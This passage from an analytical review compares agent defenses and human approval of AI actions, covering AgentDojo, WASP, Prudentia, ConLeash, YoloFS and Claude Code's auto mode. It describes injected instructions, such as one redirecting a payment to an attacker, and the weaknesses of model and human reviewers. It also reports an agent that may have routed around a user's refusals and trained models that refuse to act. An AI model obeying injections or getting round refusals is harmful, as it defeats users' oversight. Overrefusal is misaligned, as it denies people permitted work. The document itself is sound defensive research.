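| o1 | GitLab | 29.2% | 3.08 | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| o1 | Reddit | 36.1% | 1.67 | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | GitLab | 14.6% | 3.65 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini | Reddit | 61.1% | 1.08 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | GitLab | 25.0% | 3.06 | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini | Reddit | 52.8% | 1.00 | 36.1% | 63.9% |

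Prudentia completes more tasks than Basic in seven of the eight rows and ties in the other. This is because injected text often confuses Basic, while Prudentia never reads it. Both agents take a similar number of turns.

The perfect scores are largely due to the tasks. WASP asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and it can do either without reading what other users have written. Everything untrusted stays in variables, so no action fails the check. But an agent that had to answer a question in a GitLab issue would need to use the text of that issue. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to do about as well as Prudentia on WASP because the tasks don't require reading untrusted text, so this benchmark can't distinguish between them.

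The reviewer's assumed effect also differs between the AgentDojo and WASP results. On AgentDojo, the paper assumes that a person would notice and refuse any consequential action that came from an injection, so all four agents have an attack success rate of zero. On WASP, Basic must again ask before clicking, typing or opening a page, and the table counts those requests. Yet attacks still succeed against it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, as if the person's answers gave no protection.

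Part of the discrepancy comes from the intermediate rate, since an agent can start following an attacker before anyone refuses its next click. Even so, the table includes the requests Basic sends to a reviewer but leaves out the effect of the reviewer's refusals. With the perfect reviewer from AgentDojo, Basic would still average 1 to 3.65 requests but complete no attacks, and a few refusals might put it back on its task. With no reviewer, its attack success rate would stay the same and its load would be zero. Prudentia would still do better in either case, but by less than in the table.

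### Objections to the baseline

The savings on AgentDojo are relative to Basic, an agent that asks before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues justify this baseline by pointing to products that work this way, such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. If Basic never asked, its load would be zero and its TCR@0 with o3-mini would be 62.5%, higher than Prudentia's 59.1%, but it would have no defense.

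That described many products reasonably well, but it doesn't fit those that ask only about dangerous commands, or Claude Code in auto mode. Compared with such agents, information-flow control would save fewer requests and might even add some. The experiment includes no agents of this kind, so its factors apply to users who would otherwise have to approve everything.

The experiment also leaves out probabilistic defenses, which Kolluri and colleagues say offer no guarantees, citing the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. This is a good reason not to treat a classifier as equally secure, but a weaker reason not to measure one. A company might have to choose between a classifier that rarely interrupts people but misses some attacks, and labels that miss none but interrupt more often. It would need the request counts for both to make that choice.

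A third limitation is that policy checks test whether untrusted data influenced an action, not whether the action is sensible. Suppose a user asks for a payment of $100 and the agent, which has read nothing untrusted, proposes $1,000. The payment passes the check. Basic would have requested approval first, and the user might have noticed the extra zero. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that "IFC can only replace HITL for security purposes but not in general". They also list legal and ethical requirements among the reasons for requesting approval. A product that uses approvals to catch mistakes as well as attacks would have to keep some of the requests that labels make unnecessary for security.

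Assuming a perfect reviewer on AgentDojo, by contrast, favors Basic. Basic asks most often, so it gives its user the most chances to approve an attack by mistake, and a perfect reviewer never does. Real people do, so a realistic reviewer would probably widen the security gap between Basic and the agents with labels. Kolluri and colleagues note that frequent requests can wear users down. They add that an attacker can't prevent their system from asking, because it follows fixed rules about when to ask, but could still try to manipulate what the user sees in the request. They leave the design of the request screen to future work.

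### Permissions that no task needs

The usual scores leave out approval requests, and they also leave out dangerous actions that a defense would have allowed but the agent didn't propose during the test. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a notice from the landlord and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The same notice contains an injected instruction to redirect a different standing payment, for a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool. If the model ignores the injection, the attack fails and the result counts in the defense's favor, even if the defense would have allowed the theft.

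Sharma and colleagues therefore put such calls to the defense directly. Ajar, their software, replays the benchmark's own solution to a task and offers the defense other possible calls along the way. Some are necessary for the task, and others involve the wrong file, the wrong amount or an attacker's account. Across the 97 tasks this produces 10,471 tests. Each unnecessary call c has a weight w(c), from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. The main score is

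Leakage = Σ w(c) over the unnecessary calls that the defense allows / Σ w(c) over all unnecessary calls

A defense that allows everything scores 1. Because a defense can score 0 just by refusing everything, Sharma and colleagues also report how many legitimate calls each defense refuses. The table shows their results with Sonnet 5 making the defense's decisions. An "open attack" is an AgentDojo injection for which the defense would allow every call the attacker needs.

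| Defense | How it decides | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Open attacks | Task success, without → with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model predicts whether the user would permit each call | 0.081 | 8.8% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and data labels | 0.090 | 41.5% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes a list of permitted calls and updates it | 0.103 | 22.7% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
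| AC4A | A model writes an access policy once per task | 0.111 | 30.9% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model reviews each call | 0.301 | 1.3% to 2.5%, on a smaller set | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but the agent completes 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Task success is therefore a poor indicator of leakage. CaMeL has fairly low leakage and the fewest open attacks, but it refuses over 40% of the calls the agent was entitled to make. If it asked a person instead of refusing, many of the requests would be unnecessary. The refusal rate can't be converted into a HITL load, though, because an agent wouldn't propose all of these calls in a normal run.

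Of the defenses in these results, auto mode is the closest to the probabilistic alternative that Kolluri and colleagues didn't test. It lowers task success only slightly and refuses few legitimate calls, but its leakage is about three times that of the other defenses, a difference that a request count alone wouldn't show.

The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. Ajar's own rules supplied 73% of the labels, and AgentDojo's checking code didn't confirm them. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests on identical input, the defenses gave the same answer only 91% to 98% of the time. The gap between auto mode and the other four defenses is large enough to hold up despite this variation, but the order of those four is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues also tested auto mode in an unusual way, by instructing Claude Code to propose each call and showing the reviewing model no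 earlier actions.

Sharma and colleagues report no attack success rate of their own because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works even on their undefended agent, so a rate of zero would not show whether the defense helped. Newer benchmarks such as *AutoDojo* (2026) still score defenses by task success and attack success, so it is important that their attacks remain effective against newer models.

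### Defense training can damage the agent

Deterministic defenses seem to have large drawbacks partly because people assume that probabilistic ones have small drawbacks. Li and Zhao (2026) tested that assumption for training-based defenses in *The Autonomy Tax*. StruQ trains a model to obey only the part of its input marked as the user's request, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Li and Zhao ran small models with and without this training on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with a limit of ten steps. They planted no real attacks but added attack-like phrases to some tool results.

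Many of the trained models failed before they had read any tool results. The original Llama-3-8B produced a valid first action in 96.9% of tasks. With StruQ this fell to 22.7%, mostly because the output was malformed. With SecAlign it fell to 52.6%, and the model refused to act in all the remaining tasks. Mistral-7B showed nearly the same pattern.

The effect on whole tasks varied more. Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of tasks without a defense, 80.4% with StruQ and 63.9% with SecAlign, so it often recovered from a bad start. Mistral-7B fell from 50.5% to 14.4% with StruQ and to 1.0% with SecAlign. The abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks for defended models with 13% for baselines, but the 99% is for Mistral-7B and the 13% is for Llama-3-8B. Without a defense, Mistral-7B timed out on 49.5% of tasks.

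"Completed" also seems to be a weaker standard here than in AgentDojo's own scoring. Completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, so there is no separate category for agents that finish on time with the wrong result. If the two standards were the same, an 8-billion-parameter model would have beaten the 72.3% that GPT-5 scored in the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues.

Training doesn't always do this damage. Meta's version of SecAlign, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, completed 85.6% of tasks and produced a valid first action in 94.8%. These are also small, old models, and the training may do less damage to larger ones. Li and Zhao show that a training-based defense can substantially reduce task success, so it needs the same scrutiny as CaMeL or FIDES.

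They use "autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out a task at all, whereas Kolluri and colleagues use it to mean acting without approval. The two can move in opposite directions. A model that refuses to take its first step can't carry out the task, but it never asks for permission, and its HITL load is zero because that measure leaves out failed tasks.

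## Ways to ask less often and what they give up

Prudentia has to pass the same policy checks as FIDES, so its lower request counts come from better planning. FIDES's model has no information about the checks, so it sometimes proposes an action that needs approval when another route to the same result would have passed.

### How Prudentia plans around the policy

Kolluri and colleagues give Prudentia's model two kinds of information that FIDES's model lacks. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the model can see whether the conversation currently counts as trusted. A task then runs in three steps:

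1. As in FIDES, untrusted text goes into a hidden variable, and the model first tries to do the task without opening it.
2. If that isn't enough, the model calls a planning tool. It has to explain why it needs to open the variable and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.
3. The model opens the variable in one of two ways. It can ask the user to endorse the text, meaning to declare it trusted. If the user agrees, the conversation stays trusted and later actions need no approval. It can also open the variable without asking, as FIDES does, and each later action that fails the check then needs its own approval.

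The better choice depends on what the agent has to do next. For the email with ten to-do items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But endorsement wastes a request if no consequential action follows. In one logged run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The model wrote in its plan that no step after reading would need permission, so it opened the text without endorsement and finished without making any requests. However, its answer included a link from an untrusted email, and the user had to judge whether the link was safe because the policies cover only tool calls.

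Kolluri and colleagues break down the AgentDojo results by how much a task depends on untrusted text. In data-independent tasks, the agent can choose its actions without reading the text. Prudentia's TCR@0 on these tasks is up to 25% higher than FIDES's, which they attribute to Prudentia opening fewer variables unnecessarily. In data-dependent tasks, such as the to-do list, the agent must read the text to know what to do. Prudentia's HITL load on these tasks is up to 2.5 times lower, which they attribute to the choice between endorsement and approval.

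Both figures are best cases. Prudentia also differs from FIDES in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of the planning tool or the policy descriptions. Testing a version with only one of these features would help separate their effects.

The planning takes extra computation. With o4-mini, Prudentia averages 7 to 12 turns per task across AgentDojo's four settings, compared with about 3 to 7 for Basic-IFC. With GPT-4o, the only model with a full cost estimate, a task costs 0.4 to 1.1 cents with Basic-IFC and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. A few cents is cheap if it spares someone an interruption, although the user also waits longer. But the extra planning doesn't always reduce approval requests. With GPT-4o, Prudentia costs about twice as much as FIDES and asks for approval three times as often, while completing only slightly more tasks.

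### Ignoring text that doesn't matter

Information-flow control asks for approval too often partly because one untrusted input makes the whole conversation untrusted. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that rule. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that matter for the next action. RTBAS combines only the labels of those parts and blanks out any text whose label is stricter than the combined one, so the agent can't act on it. It asks the user only if the combined label fails the policy check.

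Researchers built two screeners. One is a language model that judges relevance. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

To measure confirmations, Zhong, Chen and colleagues wrote 37 test cases about payments, flight booking and shopping. They labeled by hand which tool calls would disclose private data and should therefore need confirmation. Their written definitions of the two error rates are swapped, but their discussion makes the intended meaning clear. Converted into cases, the results are:

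| Method | Unnecessary confirmation | Missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| Never ask, hide all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |

The better screener avoids eight unnecessary confirmations but misses four necessary ones. A miss shouldn't leak anything, because RTBAS is designed to hide the private data and continue without it. A miss is more likely to make a task fail, such as a booking attempted without a card number. Even if the user refused every request, the agent completed 40% of tasks with the language model as screener and 43% with attention scores, while an agent that needed confirmation for every call could complete none.

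With so few cases, a difference of three or four could easily be chance. The larger AgentDojo test doesn't settle the question, because Zhong, Chen and colleagues skipped suspicious calls there instead of asking a person to approve them. Task success in the Slack setting was only 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with attention scores. The researchers argue that many of these tasks, which involve acting on text from untrusted websites, should require a person's confirmation. RTBAS also roughly doubled the running time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 or 9.7.

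### Reusing an earlier approval

Many agents have an "always allow" button beside "allow once". Clicking it prevents later requests, but often permits far more than the user had in mind. Someone who clicks "always allow" for a search tool while the agent looks for prices in a sales folder may also have allowed the agent to search the entire home directory.

Narrow rules have the opposite problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, which lets the user choose not to be asked again about a command. A rule for the basic editing command would allow any edit of that kind, but a rule for the exact command would rarely apply again, because Codex writes long, one-off commands of up to 330 characters.

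ConLeash, the system that Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets the user choose how far an approval extends. It checks calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to files, email and other services. For each call, a language model fills in four properties, written φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩:

- l_i is where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or the whole computer.
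- l_o is where the data goes, such as the agent's conversation or the internet.
- τ records whether the data is sensitive.
- E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code.

An earlier approval φ′ covers a new call φ only if it covers all four:

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if l_i ⊑ l_i′, l_o ⊑ l_o′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A file is no broader than its folder, and permission to read is no broader than permission to read and write. If an approval covers the call, the call runs. If none does, or if two rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user and offers several scopes, such as this file or this folder. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls. ConLeash also enforces bans that users write in advance, which no later approval can override.

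Letting people limit the scope of an approval fits how they think about permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Several wanted agents to stay within a particular file or folder.

Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people. Each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow once" and "always allow" buttons. The agent's actions were prerecorded, and it overreached in four of the six tasks. In one, it sent a project update to the right company and then emailed confidential revenue data to outsiders.

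Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls needed no request because earlier approvals covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

These results don't show that ConLeash asks less often than the ordinary buttons, since "always allow" also removes requests and covers more calls per click. Li, Khabra and colleagues don't report the total number of requests for either interface. They also don't report how often participants refused the overreach, so the study provides good evidence about preferences but little about safety.

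In their second test, the researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They themselves labeled 291 of the calls as going beyond what the user had previously approved, and ConLeash flagged 278 of those (95.5%). If each flag led to a request, there would be roughly 5.6 requests per session, compared with 28.7 if the agent asked about every call. False alarms would raise the 5.6 figure. Ordinary "always allow" flagged none of the 291.

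Going beyond an earlier approval isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer may have moved on to another project. The labels also follow ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which gives it an advantage over systems with a different aim. On a separate benchmark of 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls it should have stopped.

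The language model takes 4.69 seconds to classify a call, which adds more than two minutes to an average session unless the software stores earlier classifications. The model can also misclassify a call, and the fixed rules then produce the wrong decision.

Lasting approvals also create problems later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Overlapping rules are also hard to take back. In the access-control system for agents that *AC4A* (2026) describes, removing one permission may not revoke access, because another may still allow it.

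### Confining the agent to a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage an action can do, so fewer actions need approval. Zed, a code editor, runs its agent's terminal in a sandbox by default. The agent can't write outside the project folders or use the network, but it can ask for a temporary exception if it gives a reason.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues measured how many approval requests this kind of confinement avoids. They built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Commands inside the project run without a request, while access to files elsewhere usually needs one. They gave several programming agents 112 small tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, and counted the requests per task. The simulated user always approved and chose "don't ask again" where possible.

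| Location of the file | Claude Code | Claude Code with YoloFS | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Behind a link to another location | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The two Claude Code columns are the cleanest comparison because the agent and model are the same in both. YoloFS cut requests by more than half, and task success stayed about the same (98% without it and 99% with it). Most of the reduction was in requests for work inside the project. Codex, which has a conventional sandbox, averaged the same number of requests, but it also uses a different model, so its lower count can't be attributed to the sandbox alone.

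The count for YoloFS leaves out the user's review of the staged changes at the end. Each of these tasks was a single file operation, so adding one review per task would raise the average from 0.4 to 1.4, more than Claude Code needed without YoloFS. In a long session, one review could replace dozens of requests, which would make YoloFS look much better, but the user would have more changes to check at once.

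That final review can matter because the agent may miss some damage. In another test, 11 ordinary-looking commands secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behavior, so only the user's review could have caught them. Codex's sandbox blocked the same commands, but Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so the user had little information for deciding whether to approve it.

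A sandbox can also block legitimate work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and a badly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked tests or software builds, and repeated requests to rerun commands without protection pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

Even a well-fitting sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can change its code. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, not file tools or connected services.

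### One request can authorize many actions

HITL load counts every request equally, so a designer can lower it by asking for more authority at once. With o3-mini, Basic completes about 37 AgentDojo tasks that need at least one approval, and together they take 48.2 requests. If Basic instead asked once per task for permission to do anything until the task was finished, its users would be less safe, but its load would fall to about 37 and its TCR@1 would rise from 54.4% to 62.5%, slightly above FIDES's 60.8%.

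Endorsement has a milder version of this problem. Suppose an attacker adds three items to the to-do email: send the payroll file to an outside address, delete the sent message, and give a stranger access to a shared folder. One mistaken endorsement allows all three actions, along with anything else the email leads the agent to do during the task. If the agent asked about each action instead, a mistaken approval would allow only one of them.

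Endorsement can also expose secrets. Prudentia restricts who may receive data only when the conversation is untrusted, so after an endorsement the payroll file can go to anyone. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify private data in advance, because the right decision depends on the situation, but a mistaken endorsement can have much the same effect as declassifying the data.

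We can calculate how the risks differ by assuming that the user has a 10% chance of missing the attack each time it comes up and stops the agent after spotting it.

| | Approve each action | Endorse the email |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the ten legitimate items | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one harmful action runs | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all three run | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected number of harmful actions | 0.111 | 0.3 |

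The chance of some harm is the same, but endorsement leads to nearly three times as many harmful actions on average. For endorsement to match separate approvals, the user could miss only 3.7% of poisoned emails. That might be realistic if people read one email more carefully than they read 13 requests. But an instruction buried in a long email might be harder to spot than a request to send the payroll file to a stranger.

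The AgentDojo experiment can't settle this because it assumes a perfect reviewer who stops harmful tool calls, but nobody sees the calls after a user endorses a text. For the assumption to hold, users would have to refuse every poisoned text before the agent acted on it, which is a lot to expect.

Evaluators could weight each request by the authority it grants. Counting the actions that run under an approval is easy, but it misses what an attacker could have done with the same permission. Ajar's list of unnecessary calls, which Sharma and colleagues weight from 1 to 27 by severity, offers a better starting point. For a request r, the excess authority would be

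A(r) = Σ w(c), added up over the unnecessary calls c that become possible when the user agrees to r

Approving one necessary payment would score zero because it permits nothing else, while endorsing an email would score much higher because it permits any consequential action the agent might take as a result.

Deciding which permissions are unnecessary takes work. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test this for coding agents by removing one permission at a time and checking whether the agent can still complete the task. ConLeash's four properties could help rank approvals, since access to a folder is broader than access to one file in it. But they provide no way to tell whether reading a whole folder is worse than emailing one file to a stranger, so somebody would still have to choose the weights.

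Evaluations should report excess authority alongside the number of requests, not in place of it. If one endorsement counted as ten approvals, the score would not reflect the nine interruptions that the endorsement avoided. With both numbers, a reader could see whether a defense asks less often because it needs less permission or because each request covers more.

A batch request, which Prudentia doesn't offer, might do well on both. The agent would open the to-do email without endorsement, draft all ten actions and show them together for approval. The user would answer once, and an eleventh action would need a new request. Reviewing ten actions takes longer than reviewing one, but the user would know exactly what they were allowing.

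## How people respond to approval requests

ConLeash, YoloFS and Prudentia leave some decisions to a person. The AgentDojo comparisons are based on the assumption that this person refuses every harmful action, which is hard to defend given usage data from Claude Code.

### What Claude Code users do with prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, although the two figures may cover different users and different mixes of commands.

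Users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through individual prompts by reflex. That's plausible, but the two decisions differ in other ways. A user might reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, not because it's dangerous. Plans are also easier to read. Wang and colleagues found that products show the most information with plans and file edits, and the least with single commands, which often appear as one raw line. The 39% is good evidence that people will read an agent's proposals and refuse some of them, but we can't infer from it how many commands they would refuse if they read those as closely.

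Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% of these rules as allowing any shell command and another 43% as allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

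The approval rate leaves out commands that run without a prompt. If a user approves 97 of 100 prompts in one session and turns prompts off in the next, the rate for both sessions together is still 97%.

People also let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and users with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

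The interruptions don't seem to be mainly about safety, however. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, which may be too late to stop it from sending an email or leaking a password. People who dislike working with an agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so part of the trend may reflect who stays.

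In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code after 3.5% to 5.2% of their prompts, depending on how they worked with it, and sent a correction after about 46%. So people who approve almost every command may still object to much of what the agent produces. They seem to judge the results more than the individual steps.

### The same approval rate can hide opposite reviewers

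Dangerous requests are probably rare in ordinary work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, and that figure includes actions such as emailing a customer. When dangerous requests are this rare, the approval rate is almost no evidence of how careful a reviewer is.

Suppose four people each receive 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
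|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every danger but is overcautious | 5 | 25 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only for unrelated reasons | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Never makes a mistake | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Approves without reading | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The first two people both refuse 30 requests and have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous request and the other catches none. The perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than either.

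A short formula explains why. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

With p = 0.005, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. A rise in f from 2.5% to 3% has the same effect. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell these changes apart.

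Evaluators can plant dangerous requests to measure how often people catch them, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. The result also matters for describing the agent's autonomy. The same paper points out that an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest if its user approves requests as a formality.

### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic planted dangerous requests in a study of 1,053 paid testers before it made auto mode, its model reviewer, the default in Claude Code. A research company recruited the testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether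 the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode refused 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode refused 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode allowed | Total |
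|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Based on the table, if each tester had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, the tester and auto mode together would have stopped an estimated 943 commands instead of 937. That would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In ordinary work, where nearly all commands are harmless, the person would have had to answer almost as many requests as without auto mode.

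The gain is so small partly because people tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode refused, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If people's errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6.

This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way if a model screened the commands first. They might pay less attention because they trusted the model, or more because they saw only a few doubtful requests. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

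The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands weren't harder to recognize, at least for a model.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept catching dangerous commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Even early on, they approved about five of every six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, or they may not have understood what the commands did.

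The drop from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect who reached the later prompts. People who click through quickly reach the 50th prompt sooner than careful readers. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning session lengths or the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the group with 50 or more earlier prompts may have contained more people who never read closely.

### How far the result carries over to real work

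Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify a change to the product. The difference between people (13.6%) and auto mode (89%) is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it might be much smaller for commands whose danger depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two databases holds the live customer records. Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the announcement's claims about prompt injection.

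The paid testers were working in a study environment, so they had less reason to stop a destructive command than a developer who would lose months of work to it. This probably lowered the catch rate. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised it, though likely by less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most empirical research on overseeing AI relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work.

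The published results also don't include how many harmless commands each side refused in the experiment. Auto mode is unlikely to have reached 89% by refusing commands indiscriminately, because its false positive rate in ordinary traffic is low, but that rate comes from a different test.

Anthropic also looked at real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

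These users did have a stake in the outcome, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the comparison supports only the direction of the experiment's result, not its size, because Anthropic compared only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if both modes were equally safe. People doing riskier work may also have preferred to approve actions themselves.

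Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if a person who knows the system and reads the request does much better than 13.6%.

### People do better when they expect danger

A browser game provides some evidence that they can. Players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are dangerous. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players caught about two thirds of the dangerous commands, almost five times the share in Anthropic's experiment.

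| Type of dangerous command | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete the entire disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sends data out or runs outside code | Install a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reads files outside the task | Open a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

The game was easier than Anthropic's experiment in two ways. About 34% of the game's commands were dangerous, while a long session of the experiment had a single planted command among dozens of prompts. The players were also looking for threats, while the testers thought they were doing a coding task. Together, the results suggest that many people can recognize a dangerous command but don't look for one during routine work.

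The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including one to clear out old build files (45% of the time) and one to free a network port (43%). Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. At work, each of those refusals would have delayed the agent needlessly. The players also volunteered and played for only a few minutes, so the two-thirds figure is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate over a working day.

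### What developers report

Developers describe their own reviewing as more careful than the experiment suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines 18 interviews from the summer of 2026 with a survey in which 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer to describe how they handle requests:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
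| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim requests | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

Most respondents say they look more closely at risky or unexpected requests. The planted command in Anthropic's experiment was probably both, and 86% of testers approved it. The difference may be partly because the testers had nothing at stake, but people are also poor judges of their own attention. The survey researchers suspect that more than a third of respondents have become less careful. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

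The interviews show how the carelessness develops. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another thought having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast agent. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to just test the result without reading anything.

The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a real preference. This is a problem for software that uses past approvals to learn what to allow. If a tired user approves 20 requests to change settings, the software may treat the 21st as something the user wants. Letting users write permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, users themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions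 that ran under rules they had written.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing the same thing another way. One participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the participant couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. An experiment that counts the first refusal as a catch would miss any harm the agent did afterwards by another route.

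### What incident reports add

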